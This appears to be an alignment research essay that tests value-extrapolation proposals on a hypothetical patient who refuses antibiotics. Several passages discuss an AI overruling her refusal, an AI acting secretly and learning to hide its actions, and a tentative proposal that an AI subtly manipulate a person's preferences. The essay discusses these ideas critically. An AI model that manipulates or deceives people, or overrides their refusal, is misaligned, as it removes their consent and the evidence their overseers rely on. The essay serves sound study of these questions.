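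In the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky gives muddled opposition less weight, but he is discussing disagreements between people. Applying this to two wishes in one person is an inference, and it gives little guidance, because the muddle comes from both wishes together and might weaken both. The paper does support limiting the effect of a muddle to the domain where it occurs, since Yudkowsky defines coherence as strong agreement among volitions that are unmuddled "in the domain of agreement". Ana's confusion about the infection would therefore be no reason to give less weight to her clear wish to be lenient with her brother.

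Yudkowsky also says that when spread and muddle are too high to resolve a problem, a young AI should leave it pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way. This is sensible for decisions about the future of humanity, the kind he had in mind, but for one patient with a spreading infection, leaving the problem pending has the same effect as choosing the healer. An AI following the spirit of the proposal would probably keep her alive first, since she wants that under either standard.

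### How synthesis groups and combines her standards

Preference synthesis begins by grouping similar preferences, and the grouping can change the result. Suppose the AI groups Ana's trust in the healer with her leniency towards her brother, under a general wish to stand by people who have stood by her. Her strong feelings about her brother would then add weight to her trust in the healer. If the AI instead grouped that trust with her other opinions about treatments, the group would include many preferences for doing what works. Armstrong's method allows either grouping, and meta-preferences may help the AI choose between them.

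A person may also want to be more consistent. The toy robot has a meta-preference that its preferences about eggs and cubes should mirror each other. This moves the two sets of preferences closer together by an amount that depends on the meta-preference's strength, but a difference remains. If Ana had a mild wish to judge everyone alike, the synthesis would make her a little stricter with her brother and leave most of her leniency in place. This seems right for someone who cares about consistency but cares about her family more.

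Adding preferences by weight still has a serious drawback when they concern what kind of person to be, because the total can be highest when one preference is fully satisfied and another is ignored. Armstrong accepts this for goals in the world. Someone who wants to reduce both poverty and existential risk, for example, may be happy to work only on whichever does more good. He would not accept it for being generous and reading interesting books, because he would object to a life that lacked one of them. He calls these identity preferences. *A theory of human values* would try to treat preferences about one's beliefs the same way, presumably including Ana's wishes to be firm in her faith and open to medical evidence.

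For identity preferences, Armstrong suggests a smoothed minimum. An ordinary minimum would judge each option only by the preference that it satisfies least. The smoothed version takes an average in which the less satisfied preference counts for much more. If F is how faithful Ana is and E is how well she follows evidence, and both matter equally to her, his formula gives

(F × e^−F + E × e^−E) / (e^−F + e^−E)

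where e is about 2.718. The following scores are invented. In the middle option, Ana takes the drug, lets the healer bless it, and never asks which of them cured her.

| What Ana does | F | E | Sum | Smoothed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the drug and leaves the healer | 0 | 10 | 10 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Takes the drug and keeps visiting him | 4 | 5 | 9 | 4.27 |
| Refuses the drug | 8 | 0 | 8 | 2.7 × 10⁻³ |

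The sum favours leaving the healer, but the smoothed minimum strongly favours the compromise, which partly preserves both of the things she wants to be.

If Ana could raise E from 5 to 10 in the middle option without becoming less faithful, the formula's result would fall slightly, from 4.27 to 4.01. An AI using the formula might then discourage her from understanding her own treatment. A common alternative, −ln(e^−F + e^−E), avoids this flaw and selects the same option from the table, so the flaw comes from this version of the rule rather than the idea behind it.

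Choosing where each scale starts is harder. Adding 6 to every F would not change which option has the highest sum, but it would make leaving the healer the best option under the smoothed minimum, by 6.07 to 5.03. *A theory of human values* therefore says that the rule needs a "natural zero" for each preference, and that the person's picture of the status quo is relevant to setting it. It also suggests that if someone disowns an identity preference, the AI might raise that preference's zero instead of removing it, because it is still a key part of who the person is. Raising the zero here means counting the preference as better satisfied, as adding 6 to every F does. Ana's wish for correction might then reduce her faith's influence without deleting her faith, whereas the same wish cut her trust to zero in some versions of the weight calculation.

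Using the status quo as the zero could be disastrous for Ana. She is already with the healer and refusing the drug, so the last row of the table would become 0 and 0. The compromise would become −4 and 5, and leaving the healer would become −8 and 10. The smoothed minimum would then favour refusing the drug, since every change would make her less faithful than she is now. The parliament's bargain had the same problem when its fallback was to leave Ana as she is. Her wish to recover might still save her, because it is a preference about the world, which Armstrong would add in the ordinary way.

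Armstrong treats the smoothed minimum as provisional. *Relative exchange rate between preferences* describes it as a form of strong diminishing returns, and says that ideally the AI should copy how people trade one preference against another. It would imagine Ana in situations where her faith was more or less satisfied, and see how much health she would give up to satisfy it a little more. After a month without seeing the healer, one visit might matter a great deal to her. But her trade-offs also reflect her mistake, since she thinks that choosing the healer does not harm her health. The AI would have to remove that belief before copying the rate.

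There may also be no rate to copy. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects that utility functions don't account for the possibility that some values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can measure them. Ana might find it meaningless to ask how many days of fever equal one betrayal. The objection also applies to the smoothed minimum, because the AI needs a common scale to tell which of her preferences is less satisfied.

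### How delegates and decision criteria handle domains

A moral parliament can avoid deciding whether the infection is a religious or a medical matter, because the delegates for faith and for medicine vote on the same motions either way. The earlier bargain, in which each side gave up what it cared about less, therefore still works. But if the AI tells the delegates that the healer cannot clear infections, it has already decided that part of the question is not religious.

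Ana's standard for judging her brother gives the delegates something to trade only if they disagree about it. Delegates for a theory that demands impartiality might want her to judge him as she would judge a tenant, and they could give this up in return for votes on her treatment. The medical delegates probably don't care whether she believes his excuses, so they have nothing to concede there.

In Ku's MetaEthical.AI, the outcome depends on how broadly Ana's brain encodes each criterion. At least two rules would explain why she has listened to doctors, kept praying and trusted her brother. One is "follow the evidence unless doing so would wrong someone I love", and another is "follow the evidence when somebody's body is at risk, and otherwise be loyal". They differ on the laboratory result, which she would ignore under the first rule and read under the second.

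Ku's preference for short descriptions does not help the AI choose between the two rules, because they are about equally short. The requirement to match how Ana's brain works could help, since it also covers states in which loyalty and physical danger conflict, and might reveal a difference that nobody could see in her past choices. This would fail if her brain contains no settled answer and she would form one only when she had to choose.

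The table compares the four proposals. The second column comes from their texts, and everything in the last two columns is inference.

| Proposal | Rule in the text | Her prayers and her brother | Her infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Muddled opposition counts for less, and the AI doesn't guess when muddle and spread are high | Left alone if a better-informed Ana would still approve | Antibiotics if the clash disappears; otherwise the AI probably keeps her alive and leaves her trust open |
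| Preference synthesis | The AI groups preferences and adds them by weight, perhaps with a smoothed minimum for identity | Kept, with small changes if she wants to be more consistent | Probably antibiotics and continued visits, but the zero point and the grouping can change this |
| Moral parliament | Delegates for moral theories bargain and vote | Left alone unless a theory she finds plausible objects strongly | Antibiotics, with the evidence mostly withheld, if the two sides have different priorities |
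| MetaEthical.AI | The person's own decision criteria determine which changes in value count | Kept if her criteria include these exceptions | Antibiotics if she wants "whatever clears my infection"; showing the evidence depends on how broad her criteria are |

### Two simple rules

A designer could try to avoid these complications by applying each standard only in its own domain. Ana would then follow evidence in medicine, stay firm in religion and be lenient at home. This rule fits how people live, but it doesn't settle which standard applies to an infection that belongs to two domains. People could also benefit from enlarging a domain, as the healer could by declaring every illness spiritual, or a doctor by declaring devotion a mental health issue.

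A belief that a person accepts by the standard of one part of life can also have effects in another. Suppose Ana's brother says he has stopped drinking and offers to drive her daughter to school. Ana judges his claim by her standard for family matters, but if she is wrong, he could cause a crash. Her daughter would share that risk without having agreed to the standard.

The AI could divide a mixed question into parts. It would use evidence to decide whether the healer can clear the infection, and Ana's faith to decide whether leaving him is a betrayal. This improves the rule considerably, and it is enough if her faith allows her to take the drug. If taking the drug is a betrayal under her faith, the AI has a clear answer to each part but still has to decide what to do, and neither domain has authority over the other.

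Another simple rule is to let the most general standard override the others. If that standard is "believe what the evidence supports", Ana accepts the laboratory result, but she also loses her leniency towards her brother and perhaps her prayers, although she approves of both and they do little harm. It is also unclear why this standard should count as the most general, since "stand by those who have stood by you" covers the healer, her brother and any doctor who once cared for her. Either standard can be worded more broadly, so the outcome would depend on the wording. Armstrong's synthesis has less of this problem because it goes by how strongly Ana holds a standard, not how widely it applies.

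General standards seem more useful as limits. *Relative exchange rate between preferences* treats universal moral principles as constraints on what may happen in every situation. If Ana holds that no loyalty is worth dying of a curable disease, this principle would protect her from the infection and leave her free to pray, visit the healer and believe her brother about the loan. The AI would not have to classify the infection first. But she has to hold the principle herself, and some people who refuse treatment on religious grounds know exactly what will happen to them and would reject the principle.

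## What happens when the person rejects the result

Suppose the AI finishes its work and tells Ana that she really wants to take the antibiotics and keep the healer as a friend, and she says no. She is now protecting herself from the AI's procedure, rather than protecting her trust in the healer as she was earlier. This new refusal is much more ordinary, since many people who aren't protecting an error would also object to a machine telling them what they wanted.

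### Refusing to be told

*Resolving human values, completely and adequately* discusses this reaction under the heading "You're not the boss of me!" Many people would declare on principle that their real values differed from whatever the AI computed for them. If the AI changed its answer to match, they could reject the new answer for the same reason. Armstrong was not sure how to resolve this, or whether it was much of a problem.

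In the 2019 agenda, he describes the same urge as a preference to reject any utility function that a synthesis produces, and thinks almost everyone has a weak form of it. He compares it to a "gratification", his word for a preference about how something comes about, such as wanting to win a game by a clever move. On this view, Ana may object only to how the AI imposed the result.

The AI could ask her whether she would mind the same arrangement if she and her daughter had worked it out together. If she wouldn't, she is probably objecting to the AI's involvement. If she would, the AI may have made a mistake, perhaps by giving too little weight to how much taking the drug would feel like a betrayal. Her refusal would then be a correction, which the AI would miss if it put her refusal down to rebelliousness.

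The claim about what she "really" wants is also too strong. A commenter on the 2019 agenda points out that once designers have chosen a procedure and a model of the person, there are no further "actual preferences" for the AI to check its answer against. Armstrong agrees, and says this is one reason he talks of synthesising a utility function rather than learning one. He suggests telling people that their preferences are inconsistent and that the AI will look for a good approximation. Ana might find that easier to accept than being told what she really wants.

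### When the AI can ignore a refusal

Armstrong (2018) argues that if a person would disagree equally no matter what, the AI may as well ignore the disagreement. If they would disagree more in some circumstances than in others, the AI can try to reduce the disagreement and trade it off against the person's other values.

The reasoning is that an equal penalty on every option cannot change which one is best. In the invented scores below, the AI rates each option by how well it satisfies Ana's other preferences, minus the strength of her refusal. She is healthy for now, so she can do fairly well without the AI.

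| What the AI does | Her other preferences | If she refuses every result equally | If she mostly minds being told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announces the result and acts on it | 10 | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| Gives her a draft to change | 8 | 8 − 6 = 2 | 8 − 1 = 7 |
| Withdraws | 5 | 5 − 0 = 5 | 5 − 0 = 5 |

If the AI considers only the first two options and Ana would reject both equally, her refusal does not affect the choice between them, as Armstrong says. But withdrawing avoids the refusal and has the highest score in that column. The argument therefore works only if Ana would object just as much to having no result. Someone who rejects every computed result does not meet that condition, because an AI that computed nothing would satisfy them. Armstrong does not discuss withdrawal in that passage.

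The infection changes the scores. If withdrawing would probably let Ana die, its score might fall from 5 to 1, and the AI would then overrule an equally strong refusal by 4 to 1. If she mostly minds being told, the draft would still be the best option.

The AI could also act without telling her. If she only dislikes a machine telling her what she wants, acting secretly avoids the problem and scores the full 10. If she objects to being overruled whether or not she finds out, it scores 4. An AI that mistook the second objection for the first would learn to hide what it was doing. Armstrong's method can represent the second objection because it counts preferences about the world as well as about a person's own feelings.

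### Winning her over

One of Armstrong's remedies is for the AI to construct a first version of the result and refine it with the person, which might make them more willing to accept it. Ana could raise the weight of her loyalty, for example, or add that nobody may mock the healer in front of her. The AI would learn something from her changes about what it had missed. But she could also use them to protect her error further, so the AI would need a rule for which changes to accept. Long discussions would also violate Armstrong's restriction to short questions.

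As another, more controversial remedy, he tentatively suggests that if the designers were confident that the utility function was pretty safe, they might want the AI to "subtly manipulate the human's preferences towards it." When a commenter asked why, he answered that people would otherwise insist that no machine could tell them their preferences, and that their true preferences were subtly different. He also expects people's other preferences to prevent the AI from forcibly rewriting them to want its result, but he does not say what distinguishes subtle manipulation from forcible rewriting.

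The commenter would rather let people rebel and change their utility function if they think they want to. In time, people may learn that being capricious with their AI does not serve them well. If they found out that the AI was manipulating them, they might rebel more and trust it less.

This objection is especially strong for Ana. She has forbidden people to work on her beliefs, so discovering that a machine had done it secretly would give her a good reason to refuse everything it offered, including the antibiotics. Even if she never discovered the manipulation, it would destroy evidence. Her refusal was one of the few signs that could have shown the designers that their confidence was misplaced, and her agreement afterwards would show only that the manipulation had worked. The commenter's alternative preserves this evidence, but learning from one's own caprice takes time, which a spreading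 infection may not allow.

Armstrong has also suggested that a person might agree to freeze their preferences under the AI's partial guidance, which would at least involve asking them. But he also describes people who misjudge what they will want in a distant situation and may end up railing against the past preferences that now constrain them. If Ana agreed on Monday and refused on Friday, the AI would need a reason to follow her earlier agreement.

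### What a friend may do and what an AI may do

Yudkowsky says that in everyday life, people should not extrapolate a friend's volition past the point where the friend would readily agree. If Fred says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, his answer is final, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. Yudkowsky sets this limit because he thinks people extrapolate each other too unreliably and are too inclined to meddle in other people's lives "for their own good". He notes that society makes exceptions, such as for parents and children, but calls these exceptions dangerous.

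Yudkowsky does not extend this limit to a superintelligence, writing that "different precautions apply" to genies and to humans. He imagines a genie that tries to warn Fred that his wish is dangerous. Fred indignantly orders it to stop talking back, and the genie grants the wish. Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between murder by genie bottle and murder by bullet, and he does not think that giving Fred such a genie would be helping him.

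The rule that settles Fred's case does not quite cover Ana, because she has refused to listen to the argument rather than heard it and rejected it. She is closer to the Fred who silences the genie. Yudkowsky's two reasons for restraint concern human helpers, and neither would apply to an AI that predicted Ana accurately and had no urge to meddle. But it would be hard to establish that an AI had those qualities, and Ana's protest might be the first sign that it did not.

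Yudkowsky would also have the AI avoid arguing with people or even showing them its internal reasoning. He thinks either would hurt them, because they should invent their own philosophies. Someone who argued with their own extrapolated volition might also rationalise against a good answer that they would otherwise have reached. In his view, people need an AI that will "shut up and help", and they don't have to agree with it, because it has no moral authority.

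Ana would then never be told what she really wants, so she would have no announcement to reject. This avoids the reaction Armstrong worries about, in which people reject values because they were imposed, and the AI has no need to manipulate her into agreeing. But she also can't object before the AI acts. Yudkowsky would like people to be able to understand and predict the rules they live under, which would give her some warning, but he leaves this out of the starting procedure.

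### The escape hatch and the Last Judge

Coherent extrapolated volition provides for refusal. If extrapolated humanity did not want an AI to act on its extrapolated volition, the AI would replace itself with something people did want, or shut down in an orderly way. Yudkowsky calls this an escape hatch and says it needs no extra clause because it follows from acting on people's volitions. In one of his examples, the attempt to extrapolate humanity's volition fails early and harmlessly because the AI predicts that people would not want a mere machine without an immortal soul to predict them.

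Ana might say much the same about the machine, but her refusal today would not open the hatch, because that depends on what humanity as a whole would want after extrapolation. If she knew more, she might be glad that the AI had ignored her. Yudkowsky gives some weight to a person's immediate decision, but if their future self would predictably be horrified by it, the future self may prevail despite being more distant from the person they are now. He expects direct voting to take over as people become wise enough for their decisions to match their volitions, so Ana would gain a direct say at about the time she stopped needing correction.

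A second safeguard, the Last Judge, would be a person chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness who looks at the predicted outcome before the AI acts irrevocably. The Judge answers only yes or no. Yudkowsky forbids the programmers to steer a running extrapolation towards results they like, because that would amount to taking over the world, but he lets them switch it off. He is not certain the theory will require a Judge. Armstrong calls one a sensible precaution, especially where the harm from an error would outweigh the benefit of a perfect result.

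The restriction to a single yes or no matters because a Judge who could reject one outcome after another would eventually be choosing among them. Yudkowsky would allow the programmers about three attempts, which he counts as 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of 3). He thinks anyone who flipped through sixteen solutions looking for a good one would need to rethink the whole strategy.

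Yudkowsky also doubts that a horrified reaction proves much. Many Americans of 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage if they had been shown the year 2000, and he expects any good future to contain something that horrifies people now. Ana's "no" could be a reaction of this kind, and so could the Judge's. That is presumably why Yudkowsky wants a tolerant Judge, but a tolerant Judge might also accept something that deserved a veto.

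Giving a veto to an improved version of a person creates other problems. *The proposal to add a “Last Judge” to an AI* describes a case in which designers try to extrapolate a man called Steve but, because they misunderstand what a human mind is, produce a mind that differs from him in important ways. This mind understands the mistake and sees the danger, which Steve does not. But it knows that it did not come from a human and feels uncomfortable about vetoing a human project, so it lets the launch go ahead.

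Requiring the extrapolated mind to approve of the procedure that produced it would not help much. The same post describes a possible mind, Dave, who approves of any procedure that produces Dave. The requirement favours minds like his, so Steve could end up with Dave as his representative even if every reasonable extrapolation of Steve would reject such a procedure. The post concludes that asking an idealised Steve to judge the idealisation is circular. It accepts that such a check might catch some errors, but objects to relying on it for safety. Similarly, an extrapolated Ana's approval of overruling the present Ana would be weak evidence that the AI had extrapolated her correctly.

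### Seats without an exit

In a moral parliament, a person's refusal gets seats if it follows from a moral theory that the person finds plausible. Ana might have 30% credence in the view that nobody may settle another person's values by calculation. The delegates for this view could vote for the antibiotics in return for a promise that the AI will ask before it acts and will never call the result her true values. That deal might meet most of her objections.

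Delegates whose theory condemns the whole exercise cannot leave the parliament, however. On the standard model, the parliament decides regardless of what its members think of it, and delegates who refuse to bargain are outvoted. They would have a veto only if the fallback were to leave Ana as she is. They could propose that the parliament not decide her values at all, but it is unsettled whether delegates may bargain over its rules.

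In a parliament of people, designers could try to let people reject the result by allowing only outcomes that leave nobody worse off. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* considers this rule for a version of coherent extrapolated volition that uses such a parliament for billions of people. It argues that no powerful AI would pass. Somebody will sincerely believe that a powerful AI must punish heretics, and that a world under an AI that neglects this duty is worse than a world without one. At least one heretic will object to being punished, so any powerful AI would be unacceptable to one of these two people.

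A commenter replies with an example in which one fanatic likes each cake he gets exactly as much as he dislikes each cake that goes to a heretic. If he gets eleven cakes and nine heretics get one each, he gains 11 − 9 = 2 and every heretic gains 1, so the rule permits the deal. The answer is that some people wouldn't compromise their morals for any amount of cake. The commenter still expects that some acceptable outcome exists, partly because extrapolation might change the fanatic's mind, but gives a 20% chance that such objections rule out every outcome.

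Ana might also refuse to let a machine settle her values no matter what she was offered in return. If her refusal could stop the whole system, so could anyone else's, and people who wanted its help would get none.

*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* proposes a narrower protection, giving each person meaningful influence over which preferences about that person the AI adopts. Its example is another Dave, who likes cracking his knuckles and wants to keep liking it. Everybody else wants him to stop liking it, and the AI could change him without side effects. Nobody in the example has any view about autonomy. An AI that does what the group wants would change Dave, and an AI that gave him this influence would leave him alone, so no AI can always do what the group wants and also give each person this influence.

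Extrapolated humanity might well protect Dave and Ana, since real groups contain many people who care about autonomy, but that protection would depend on what other people wanted. Giving Ana her own influence would remove that dependence but leave open whether the present Ana or a better-informed one should exercise it. It would make little difference to Armstrong's synthesis or Ku's MetaEthical.AI when applied to her alone, since both already take their inputs from her.

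### Consent as an input or as a limit

All four proposals treat Ana's present "no" as an input, but none lets it stop the procedure from being applied to her. Armstrong gives it a weight, Yudkowsky counts it alongside what she would decide later, and the parliament gives seats to any moral theory behind it. For Ku, her refusal would matter if it expressed one of the criteria she uses to decide what to value. The readings of the parliament and Ku are inferences, because their published rules do not mention a person who rejects the answer.

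Yudkowsky gives the fullest defence of leaving a right to refuse out of the starting design. He argues that an AI can learn of an inalienable right only from people who believe in it, so a designer who wrote one in would be deciding for everyone else. If he wrote down ten such rights, he thinks he would get at least three wrong. He also prefers to start with a collective procedure because it could later hand control to individuals, whereas one that started with individuals could never be revised collectively. He adds that six-month-old infants have no wish to become adults, so an AI that followed only their own volitions might never let them grow up. He guesses that humanity would add a bill of rights to whatever replaced the first procedure, and this could include a right to refuse.

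One questioner still worried that the procedure could coerce people, and wanted a minority who believed in such a right to have power only over themselves. Yudkowsky replied that no one had promised moral caution would be comfortable. His argument is persuasive about who should write the rules for humanity, but it offers Ana little until humanity has written them. If the first procedure is wrong about her, her protest is a check that does not depend on its calculations, but he lets the AI outweigh it.

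Making consent a firm limit would preserve that check. The AI could compute anything about Ana but could not treat her, or alter her beliefs, while she refused. She might then die of an infection that it could easily have cured. Designers who accepted this risk would still have to decide what she had consented to, because she has also asked for evidence to correct her medical judgement. The AI could interpret that request as advance permission, or interpret her refusal as withdrawing it.
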